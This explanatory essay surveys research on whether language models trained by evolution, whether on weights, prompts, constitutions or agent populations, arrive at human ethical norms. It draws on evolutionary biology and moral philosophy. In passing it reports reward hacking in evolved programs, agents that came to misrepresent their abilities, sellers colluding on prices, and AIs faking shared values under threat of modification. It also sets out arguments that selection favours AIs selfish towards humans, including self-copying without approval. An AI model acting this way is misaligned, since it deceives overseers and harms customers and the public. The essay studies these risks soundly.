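# Do language models trained by evolution arrive at human ethical norms?

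## What does it mean to evolve a language model's principles?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a text by training on a large amount of human writing. Its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) determine what it does. An agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it use tools, keep notes and act again on the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness.

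Developers have mostly given these systems standards of conduct in one of two ways. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places the methods on a spectrum, from rules that people write and impose to preferences that the system learns from examples or from people's ratings of its answers, without any stated principles. A constitution belongs near the rule-based end. It is a short list of principles, such as "protect people's privacy", that developers give an agent and tell it to follow. Anthropic popularised the term in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against such a list. A constitution is easy to inspect because anyone can read it, but its writers have to foresee the cases it will apply to. Discussing Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human being,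 Tennant and colleagues point out that defining harm for a machine that may meet any situation remains a great challenge. Learned preferences adapt better to new cases, but they are open to reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure.

Evolutionary training gives people less control over the content of a model's principles. Someone makes varied copies of a model, its constitution or a whole agent, scores them, and builds the next round from the best. The final rules may be ones that nobody wrote. Agents can also revise their own instructions based on experience. The worry examined here is that agents that learn, rewrite and discover their own moral rules may end up with rules that people would not accept.

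### Variation, fitness and selection

Evolution in this sense requires only that copies differ, that their differences pass on to the next copies, and that some variants tend to leave more successors than others, so it can happen outside biology. Fitness is the score or success that determines which variants leave more.

Suppose that 10% of a population of agents follow the rule "share what you can spare", that the other 90% follow "keep it", and that sharers leave 1.1 copies for every copy that keepers leave. The ratio of sharers to keepers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after *t* rounds it is 1.1^*t* ÷ 9. The first round raises the sharers' share of the population only from 10% to 10.9%, which an observer could easily miss. They become the majority at round 24, with 52.3%, and pass 91% after another 24 rounds. This calculation doesn't depend on what the rule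 says, so if keepers had the same advantage, sharing would die out at the same pace.

Evolution requires copying that is accurate but not perfect. A model that only copies its own weight file makes no errors, so it multiplies without evolving. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a program, which then trains a successor to write out the same program. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the rest broke the program. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the models copy but the computer never runs. One model wrote "evs." for "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error, a minimal example of heritable variation.

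*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple example of the whole process. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). Every answer earned an agent 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (roughly a piece of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out, and a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

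After 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, although that market did not penalize accuracy. This model's correct answers tend to come with longer working, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy. The agents could not have been scheming, because they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. The result is worrying for moral rules because it shows that a disposition can disappear from a population without anyone selecting against it.

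Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the experiment without selection, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random. By the end, chance alone had left descendants of only about seven of the twenty founders, an effect the sum above leaves out. Accuracy in these runs rose from 38% to 67%. The change varied too much between runs to be statistically significant, but the model rewriting the prompts may have tended to make them more thorough even without selection. A language model asked to vary a constitution may likewise introduce its own biases.

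### Sorting the methods

Researchers use "evolution" for rather different procedures, and it helps to compare them by what varies, where the variants come from and what determines which ones last.

Evolution can vary a language model's weights, a written constitution, the make-up of a population of agents, or the prompt and memory of a single agent. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the weights, while *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) first merges several expert models into one and then adds the noise. Kumar and colleagues evolved a written constitution for a simulated society. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) places agents with different moral dispositions in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers and records which dispositions survive.

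Random noise carries no information about what a weight does, and many of the changes it makes do nothing useful. A language model rewriting text starts from sentences that already make sense and draws on what it has learned from human text, so it can produce clever variants, including ways to cheat. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One user described a run in which the system defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A constitution evolved the same way could keep the word "fair" but change what counts as fair.

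Finally, selection may depend on a score that people chose, on competition for resources, or on another model's output. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) includes experiments in which a reward model, Beaver-Cost, penalises unsafe output while a model improves itself, so the standards built into Beaver-Cost shape the result. Competition requires no stated goal. In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) describes simulated worlds in which small neural networks find food and water and reproduce with random mutations, or die out. Under the right conditions they evolved long foraging journeys, and some evolved the ability to fight rivals for resources. Those networks contained nothing from human writing, whereas a language model has been exposed to many human norms before the first round of selection. Finding such norms at the end therefore does not show that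 selection produced them.

| Work | What varies | What produces the variation | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | a model's weights | random noise | a score people chose |
| Kumar and colleagues | a written constitution | a language model's rewriting | a score for the stability of a society |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | the prompts of 20 agents | a language model's rewriting | bankruptcy in a market |
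| *Why Are We Moral?* | the mix of moral dispositions | the experimenters, at the start | survival |
| Ying and colleagues | one agent's instructions | the agent's own reflection | no selection between rivals |

The last row represents much of the work called self-evolution. Ying and colleagues had agents bid against each other for contracts, and the agents came to misrepresent what they could do. But as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, no population-level selection took place. Each agent reviewed its results and rewrote its own instructions, a process that would be more exactly called "learning from experience". The 24-round calculation doesn't apply here, because no rule spreads by being copied more than another. The outcome depends on how the agent interprets its successes and failures, and the starting model's values influence every revision. A deceptive rule that arises this way is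 better evidence of how a model reasons under pressure than of what competition between many variants would favour.

### Evolving the weights themselves

The purest case of evolution without a language model's guiding hand is the family of methods known as evolution strategies. Until recently most researchers assumed that these could not work on a large language model, because random search among billions of numbers looked hopeless. Qiu and colleagues showed otherwise with a very simple version:

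1. Take a trained model with weights θ and choose a score, such as the share of puzzles it solves.
2. Make *N* copies. Add to each its own random noise ε, drawn from a bell curve separately for every weight and multiplied by a small number σ.
3. Let every copy answer the same questions, always picking its likeliest next token, so that differences in score come only from the noise in the weights.
4. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the spread. The results, *R*, are positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the rest.
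5. Shift the original weights towards the noise of the good copies and away from the noise of the bad ones, with a step size α. Then discard the copies and begin again.

The fifth step is the update rule:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (1/*N*) × (*R*₁ε₁ + *R*₂ε₂ + … + *R*_Nε_N)

Suppose one weight gets noise of +1, 0 and −1 in three copies of the model, and the scores fall evenly from the first copy to the last. The adjusted scores are then 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Multiplying each by its noise and averaging gives 0.82. With the step size that Qiu and colleagues used on their main task, 0.0005, the weight goes up by about 0.0004. The same calculation updates every other weight at the same time. The next generation therefore starts from a blend of all the copies, weighted by their scores.

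Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights at most. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies for models with billions. They tested evolution mainly on Countdown, a symbolic arithmetic puzzle, and compared it mainly with forms of reinforcement learning, the usual method, which has a model try out answers and then uses calculus to make the better ones more likely. On a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, evolution raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best form of reinforcement learning reached 43.8%. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, evolution raised accuracy from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best form of reinforcement learning reached 51.3%. Evolution scored higher on all seven models with the same settings throughout, even though the researchers searched for the best settings for each reinforcement learning method. On standard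 mathematics benchmarks, the two approaches scored about the same.

The result on reward hacking bears more directly on principles. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model only for short answers. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for straying from the starting model. The evolved models never did so, though they faced no such penalty, and they stayed closer to the starting model at similar levels of reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many models with slightly different weights. A cheat that works only for one exact setting of the weights raises that average very little.

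They conclude from this, in a statement on the paper's wider impact, that evolved models are "less likely to lose ethical guardrails" and may be easier to train for ethical behaviour. No experiment in the main text tests either claim. The absence of nonsense symbols in a model's output is weak evidence that the model will keep its ethics, and later work on drift makes that evidence look weaker.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn, once with evolution strategies and once with GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the tasks. Evolution changed the weights 87 to 107 times as much in total, and these changes affected tasks the model wasn't being trained on at the time. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 on a standard measure of divergence, against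 0.01 for GRPO, though the size of this effect varied a good deal from run to run. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution but rose slightly under GRPO. Instruction-following improved under evolution. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports weight changes about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's, along with a steady loss of earlier skills.

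Hoy and colleagues trace the drift to the update rule. In any direction that does not affect the score, the values of *R* are unrelated to the noise, so the sum in the fifth step moves the weights at random. These random moves add up, and the squared distance travelled grows with the number of weights and the number of rounds and shrinks as the population gets larger. If a model's honesty has no effect on its Countdown score, selection on that score does not preserve it. Hintze found the same pattern in the tiny replicators, where the selected part of the genome adapted and the rest drifted. A principle outside the score may therefore drift, or, like accuracy in Pilgrim's token market, it may change along with another trait that selection does act on. Experiments are needed to determine which happens to a given moral disposition.

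No study seems to have evolved a language model's weights with evolution strategies and then compared the resulting values with human moral judgement. Searches of arXiv, the main archive for such papers, turn up none, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Several papers have titles that sound close to this topic but study something different. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) offers evolution strategies for "alignment", which usually means fitting a model to human preferences, but tests them on mathematics problems because those have unambiguous right answers. *When Evolution Strategy Meets Language Models Tuning* includes a human alignment task, on which its method performs comparably to others, but the variation in that method comes from sentences the model produces, which a reward function scores. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) uses a related technique, testing perturbed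 weights, to try to make safety training harder to undo by tampering. *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab, which produced the original result, covers follow-up research on reasoning, confidence, compressed models and theory. For now, the evidence on evolved principles has to come from prompts, constitutions and populations of agents.

### Four ways to match human norms

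Human norms are the standards of conduct that people hold and enforce. An evolved principle can match these norms in its wording, in the judgments it leads to, in the behavior it produces, or in whose interests count under it. A principle that matches in one of these ways may not match in the others.

The wording of an evolved prompt is the easiest thing to check but the least informative. In Pilgrim's token market, the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "respond as quickly as possible" and "Silence is mandatory". Few people would object to an arithmetic service with those instructions, but the service gave wrong answers nine times out of ten.

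A verdict is an answer to what someone ought to do in a described case. Researchers can put the same cases to people and models and measure how much their verdicts differ. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people in this way and found that the distance from human preferences shrank by about 21% with each tenfold increase in model size. This figure describes what models choose when asked, rather than their conduct, which is what they do when the choice is real to them, for instance when a false statement would win them a contract.

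If these checks cover only how agents treat one another, they can all miss the question of whose interests count. Tian, whose work Pilgrim and colleagues cite, found that agents in a market could learn to coordinate their prices. Two sellers who do this are cooperating and being loyal to each other, but their customers pay higher prices. A study that scored only the sellers' dealings with each other would record a good match with human norms of loyalty and reciprocity.

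All four are questions of fact about people, and a match on every one would not show that the people are right. Many societies have accepted slavery, and an agent that matched their norms would have accepted it too. An evolved rule that people reject could also be better than theirs. Tennant and colleagues set aside the question of which values a machine should have, noting that people differ in their values and that judgements shift with time and context. This variation also limits how precisely anyone can measure a match. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether evolved principles agree with what people believe, but only for a stated group of people at a stated time.

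## Why might evolved principles resemble human morality, and why might they not?

According to one theory, moral rules are lasting solutions to problems that people living in groups keep facing, such as how to stop others from taking help without returning it. If so, AI agents that faced the same problems might arrive at similar rules. But agents may face different problems, or they may solve them among themselves in ways that leave people out.

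### Human morality as a set of solutions

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, call this theory "morality-as-cooperation". They draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the games they use, one side's gain need not be another's loss, so everyone can do better by behaving in the right way. They derive seven kinds of behaviour from these games and predict that people in every culture will regard them as good.

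| Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources among relatives | helping family | 47 |
| Acting together for a common gain | helping one's group | 44 |
| Stopping free riders | returning favours, avenging injuries | 43 |
| Settling conflicts without a costly fight | showing bravery | 32 |
| Settling conflicts without a costly fight | deferring to superiors | 35 |
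| Dividing something both sides want | splitting it fairly | 9 |
| Deciding who keeps what | respecting prior possession | 54 |

The researchers tested the prediction by searching 3,460 paragraphs of ethnographic writing about 60 societies across six regions of the world. They found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and all but one were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, an ethnographer reported, admired open theft because it showed the thief was not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk record approval of respect for property.

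This is good evidence that people rarely condemn these behaviours, but it doesn't show that all societies rank them the same way. The researchers could code from the records whether people approved of a behaviour, but not how strongly, or which duty took priority when two conflicted. The evidence on fairness is limited, and the coders at first often disagreed about which passages counted.

In a comment published alongside the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation. Every culture has moral views about sex, and people care a great deal about the treatment of the dead. Bloom also suggested that the wrongness of hitting someone may be more central to morality than the value of bravery or property. If he is right, agents could converge on every cooperative rule and still miss part of what people care about.

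The seven behaviours also include much partiality. Under the coding instructions, favouring one's group and going to war to defend it counted as helping the group. Refraining from theft counted as respect for property even if people refrained only from stealing from members of their own group. A population of AI agents could show all seven behaviours and still treat humans as outsiders.

The case for convergence runs as follows:

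1. Human norms are largely solutions to recurring problems of cooperation.
2. Selection tends to find similar solutions wherever the problems are similar.
3. AI agents that evolve together will face similar problems.
4. Their principles will therefore largely match human norms.

The ethnographic study supports only the claim about human norms. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) provides some evidence that selection can find a familiar solution. It presents a mathematical model of helping based on reputation, in which a norm is a rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation. Mutation and selection produced one simple, robust norm. Individuals earn a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing to help someone bad, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. The norm can't have been copied from human writing, because the model contained none, but the researchers had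 decided in advance that norms would concern help and reputation. The norm is recognisable but harsh, because it would condemn someone for feeding a known cheat, and many people would not.

The argument for a resemblance depends mostly on the claim that AI agents will face problems similar to those humans face. Curry and colleagues expect even human societies to rank their values differently when they face different problems of cooperation, so their theory does not predict that evolved principles will match human morality under every kind of selection.

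### When cooperation evolves

Helping leaves the helper with fewer successors, so selection tends to remove it unless the benefit comes back to helpers. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak summarised five ways this can happen, each with a simple condition. In the table below, *c* is the number of successors the helper loses and *b* is the number the recipient gains. The final column applies each mechanism to an AI agent's treatment of people.

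| Mechanism | How the benefit comes back | Helping can spread if | What would extend it to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | the recipient shares the helper's heritable traits | *b*/*c* > 1/*r*, where *r* is relatedness | nothing obvious, since people do not carry an agent's heritable traits |
| Direct reciprocity | the same two individuals meet again | *b*/*c* > 1/*w*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting | people can return something the agent needs |
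| Indirect reciprocity | helpers gain a good reputation | *b*/*c* > 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | agents shun those that mistreat people |
| Network reciprocity | helpers form clusters | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | people are part of the clusters |
| Group selection | groups of helpers outcompete other groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | groups that treat people well do better |

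Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Helping spreads among full siblings, who have a relatedness of 1/2, because the gain only has to be more than twice the loss. Kinship alone isn't enough for first cousins, who have a relatedness of 1/8, because the gain would have to be more than eight times the loss. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper that combines kinship and reciprocity in one game, gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on their genes by helping the queen.

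Relatedness between AI agents depends on the traits that vary and get copied. In Pilgrim's market only the prompts competed, so running on the same model didn't make the agents kin in this sense. Two agents with the same prompt would be close kin to each other but not to a human.

### Convergence applied to AI

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral norms to the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved this shape separately because both have to move through water. Similarly, Sekatskaya argues that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AI systems could acquire values friendly to humans by inheriting them from earlier models or by discovering that it is rational to hold them.

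Sekatskaya limits the argument to agents that live in a society where cooperation remains mutually beneficial. The example is similarly limited, because a rule against killing members of one's own group protects humans only if the agents count them as members.

A powerful AI that no longer needed people might also delete its concern for them. Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. People with a moral sense would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward for taking it and faced no punishment, because they care about babies now. An AI that identified with its values would refuse to delete them for the same reason. Sekatskaya thinks AI systems could identify with their values only if they had legal rights, since agents under threat of modification would pretend to share their makers' values.

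The reply works better for a single deliberating agent than for an evolving population. If copies that happen to lose a value leave more successors, the value can disappear even if every agent that holds it would refuse to give it up. Accuracy declined in Pilgrim's token market without any agent deciding to abandon it.

Proponents of Emergent Machine Ethics, a research programme on norms that AI systems and people form by interacting, look for conditions that would make cooperative norms evolutionarily stable. A cooperative population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its former state after a small invasion by any mutant type, such as a few exploiters. They propose that AI systems and people evaluate one another's conduct, and that designers use limits on computing power and communication to encourage cooperation. They hope for convergence but say that nothing guarantees it. Because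 their programme is a plan for bringing convergence about, it offers little evidence that convergence would happen unaided.

### Other conditions of life, other duties

Charles Darwin gave the classic example of divergence from human morality in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin still expected such creatures to have a conscience and some sense of right and wrong.

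Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, adds the example of lions. Males often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon become receptive to mating with these males. Street argues that if humans had evolved similar instincts, our considered moral judgements would also have been very different and would have loosely reflected those instincts.

The argument from such cases to AI has two premises: the conditions in which norms evolve determine much of their content, and AI agents live in conditions that differ from our ancestors' in morally important ways. It follows that their norms will probably differ from ours. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. An agent can run as thousands of copies, restart from a saved state after a shutdown, and leave successors without raising them, so rules about death and family may have little use in a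 population of such agents. But two agents that trade can still cheat each other, so the problem that reciprocity addresses remains. Norms of exchange therefore seem more likely to match ours than norms about kinship or killing.

Language models, unlike bees or lions, start out with human norms and the reasons people give for them. Selection or drift can still move a population away from them over many rounds. A short experiment could find a close match to human morality only because the starting values had not had time to change.

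Defenders of convergence and of divergence agree that similar conditions tend to produce similar norms, but they disagree about the conditions that AI agents will face. In most experiments, people set those conditions when they choose the fitness score. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (Waldner, 2025) describes two sets of actions, those that meet an ethical standard and those that bring enough success to remain viable. Only actions in both sets can be ethical and also last under competition. The argument for convergence amounts to a claim that this overlap is large.

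### Will selection favour AI systems that neglect people?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the overlap will be small where human interests are concerned:

1. Natural selection acts on systems that compete and vary.
2. AI systems will compete and vary.
3. Selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species.
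4. The most successful AI systems will therefore probably be selfish towards humans.

"Selfish" has a technical meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI that automates a task and leaves many people without jobs is selfish in this sense, even if it has no malice and no idea what a human being is. So is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent successors, which people happen to understand less well.

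AI systems clearly compete and vary, so the argument that selection will make them selfish depends mainly on whether selfishness towards humans would help them survive and spread. Examples from the wild may be a poor guide to that, because people decide which AI systems to buy, copy and shut down. In this respect AI development resembles dog breeding, in which people favoured animals that were useful and safe to keep. A system that harmed its customers would usually lose them.

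This is the best reply to Hendrycks, but customers' choices protect only some people. When an employer freely chooses an AI system to replace staff, the system spreads even though the workers lose their jobs. Customers can also be wrong about what they are choosing. And their choices will matter less if agents start to earn money, rent computing power and copy themselves without anyone's approval.

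Waldner expects AI systems to cooperate with humans at first, because software without a body needs people to act for it in the physical world. Cooperation might turn into exploitation later, so Waldner favours institutions that would keep ethical systems competitive. Chassang has modelled a case in which helping humans gives agents no reproductive advantage.

Good relations among the agents would not solve this problem. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies Nowak's five mechanisms to tumours, whose cells can help one another while destroying the body they live in. In a milder example, Tian's sellers coordinated their prices at their customers' expense.

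### Do human values deserve to be the standard?

Evolution shaped human values too, and some philosophers think this gives us a reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it either way.

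Street uses the evolution of values to challenge realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes. The argument takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous indirect influence on the content of human values.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it led our ancestors to grasp those truths.
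3. If there was no relation, most of our values are probably mistaken.
4. The claim that selection led our ancestors to the truth is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realism therefore has no satisfactory account of how evolution relates to moral truth.

If selection shaped our values without any relation to moral truth, Street says, trusting them is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Street argues that reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because people can assess a value only by relying on other values, which selection also influenced.

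Street's argument depends mostly on the claim that selection did not track moral truth. She defends this claim by offering a simpler explanation of our moral judgements. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more of them. Adding that the judgement was true explains nothing more. The simpler explanation also covers our tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. Many people now think this tendency is wrong, so it would be odd to explain it as a perception of moral truth.

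Realists have answered in several ways. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Selection led our ancestors to enjoy certain things and to value what they enjoyed. If the claim is true, many of their values were correct even though selection never had to track moral truth. If it is false, realists can accept that our values are badly mistaken. Either way, Skarsaune argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced about moral knowledge. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that selection did track moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

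Street's solution is to give up realism and hold that truths about value depend on the attitudes of valuers. Dale and Saad note that moral facts would then have been different if evolution had taken a different course. AI agents that evolved strange values might therefore be making no mistake by their own standards, even though people would have good reason, by human standards, to oppose them.

### What debunking means for alignment

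Aligning an AI presupposes that people can identify suitable values to give it. Dale and Saad discuss an ambitious argument that we have none, because evolution produced our values without tracking moral truth and so left them all deeply and incurably wrong. They consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. It may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

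Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. Philosophers have used evolution to cast doubt on egoism, the desire for retribution and favouring our own species. Any of these arguments could change which values an AI should have. For example, if people are biased against digital minds only because their ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with any, that would weaken the case for ignoring such minds. Dale and Saad do not claim that all these arguments succeed, but they think even a disputed one can justifiably lower our confidence in a value.

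The same reasoning applies more directly to an AI's evolved values, because researchers have a record of how selection worked. If a market selected agents only for profit, and the survivors approved of misleading customers, selection for profit would explain their approval whether or not misleading customers was right. Similarly, if the rewards of cooperation produced both human norms and the agents' norms, agreement between them would not be independent evidence that either was correct.

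Dale and Saad also consider AI systems that apply debunking arguments to their own values. A system that first met such an argument after its release might abandon values that had seemed secure in training. Removing the relevant ideas from its training data would probably not prevent this, since they are scattered through human writing and a capable system could work them out again. A system taught to accept good debunking arguments might learn to reject favouritism towards its own group and then go on to reject justified concern for friends and family. It would also know that people helped choose its values, and that people often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to truth. Agents that can rewrite their own principles seem especially vulnerable, because they could act immediately on any debunking argument they accepted.

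### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. Overseers can correct an AI that is slow to accept a good argument, whereas a powerful AI that accepts a bad one might cause a catastrophe. They want a method that works for capable systems that understand debunking arguments, favours keeping existing values, allows for correction and isn't too burdensome to use.

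One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks. The members can affect the world only by voting, and the parliament acts only when a large share of them, perhaps all, agree. Different debunking arguments should sway different members, so a bad argument will usually lead to inaction. Overseers can then update the members and might also keep a veto.

Dale and Saad propose a test using three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, but report no results. Developers would train one copy to answer as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on overall welfare. They would train another to answer as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their effects, and the third to defend common-sense morality. All three would receive invented evidence that the human belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. They would then vote on whether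 to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. The group would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

The proposal relies on members making different mistakes. If a bad argument had an independent 10% chance of swaying each of three members, it would sway all three 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always made the same mistakes. Three copies of one model share most of their training, so they may be less independent than they seem, even when instructed to defend different moral theories. Members that debate before they vote could also talk one another into an error or make deals, which is why Dale and Saad consider having them reason separately.

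Inaction also has to be safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it often isn't in combat or on a motorway. Selection could cause a further problem, because overseers who kept replacing members that blocked profitable proposals would gradually breed a parliament that approved such proposals.

### What each side predicts

If the argument for convergence is right, populations that start with different models and different values should move towards the same rules when they face the same cooperation problem. Changing the problem should change the rules in a predictable direction. Curry and colleagues suggest, for example, that reciprocity and fairness matter more where people often deal with mobile strangers of equal status. Researchers could look for such effects in simulated bands of hunter-gatherers. If the agents merely inherited their norms, the match with human morality should be closest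 at the start and may weaken over time, and populations built on different starting models should keep different rules for longer.

The argument for divergence is that agents will evolve whatever rules raise their fitness score, even when people object to the result. Agents may treat one another well but treat people badly. Hendrycks's account suggests that agents will care less about people as competition grows stronger and as people lose control over which agents get copied. Sekatskaya's condition suggests the same, because it makes the survival of shared norms depend on cooperation that benefits both sides.

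An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the agents' dealings with one another the same and changing only whether helping people brings them more successors. If the agents' principles matched human morality only when helping people brought more successors, that would support the view that agents care for people as useful partners. If their concern for people persisted over many rounds in which it reduced their number of successors, long enough for the effects of chance and inheritance to fade, that would be strong evidence against Hendrycks's argument.

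## How closely do language models match human moral judgement before any evolution?

A language model has been exposed to many human norms before the first round of selection, so its later agreement with people means little unless researchers know how closely it agreed with them at the start. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, divides this earlier training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from human text. In post-training, developers adapt it to follow instructions and fit human values, usually with a smaller set of examples or with people's ratings of its answers.

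Agreement between models and people on moral questions is hard to measure. A model may have seen the test questions during training and could then repeat the usual answer without applying any principle. Ye and colleagues also question whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model.

### Verdicts on cases

In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with scoring guides by professional philosophers. Each guide lists points that a good analysis should cover, such as who would be affected. Another language model checks which points each answer covers. Leading models scored only about 60–75%, so they seemed weak at moral reasoning.

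Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of this result to the test, in which philosophers wrote lists of relevant points but models wrote essays. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists as well. On 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays covered 68–72%. Four small models did almost as well with lists (81–86%) but much worse with essays (53–58%).

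Zhu and Lazar then looked at how the philosophers had worded their points. The benchmark's instructions called for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged 5,043 of the 11,450 points as too specific and proposed new wording, which a second model reviewed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

The comparison of lists is good evidence that models know most of the considerations a philosopher would raise. The higher scores after rewriting are weaker evidence, because general points are easier to satisfy and a language model chose which points to rewrite. On the new version, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguishes the two. No people wrote essays under the same conditions, so a typical human score is unknown. Philosophers are also an unusual group, and a model could list every consideration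 they would raise and still weigh them differently from most people.

Zhu and Lazar also cite less favourable results. In one study, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' verdicts by more than 30%. In another, Grizzard and colleagues found that models' ratings agreed poorly with people's on measures other than correlation. Ratings can correlate perfectly without matching, as they would if a model rated every act two points more harshly than people did.

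The wording of a moral question can affect the answer as much as the case itself. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. People approve of pulling the lever much more often than they approve of pushing.

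Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their study with four models, asking each original question 1,000 times. Himmelreich then tested four wordings, asking each model 100 times per wording. The original wording named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The second described the case in full, and the third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The fourth, which only reversed the order of "yes" and "no", is not in the table.

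| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Lever, "permissible?" | Push, described | Push, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% yes | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 43% | 9% |

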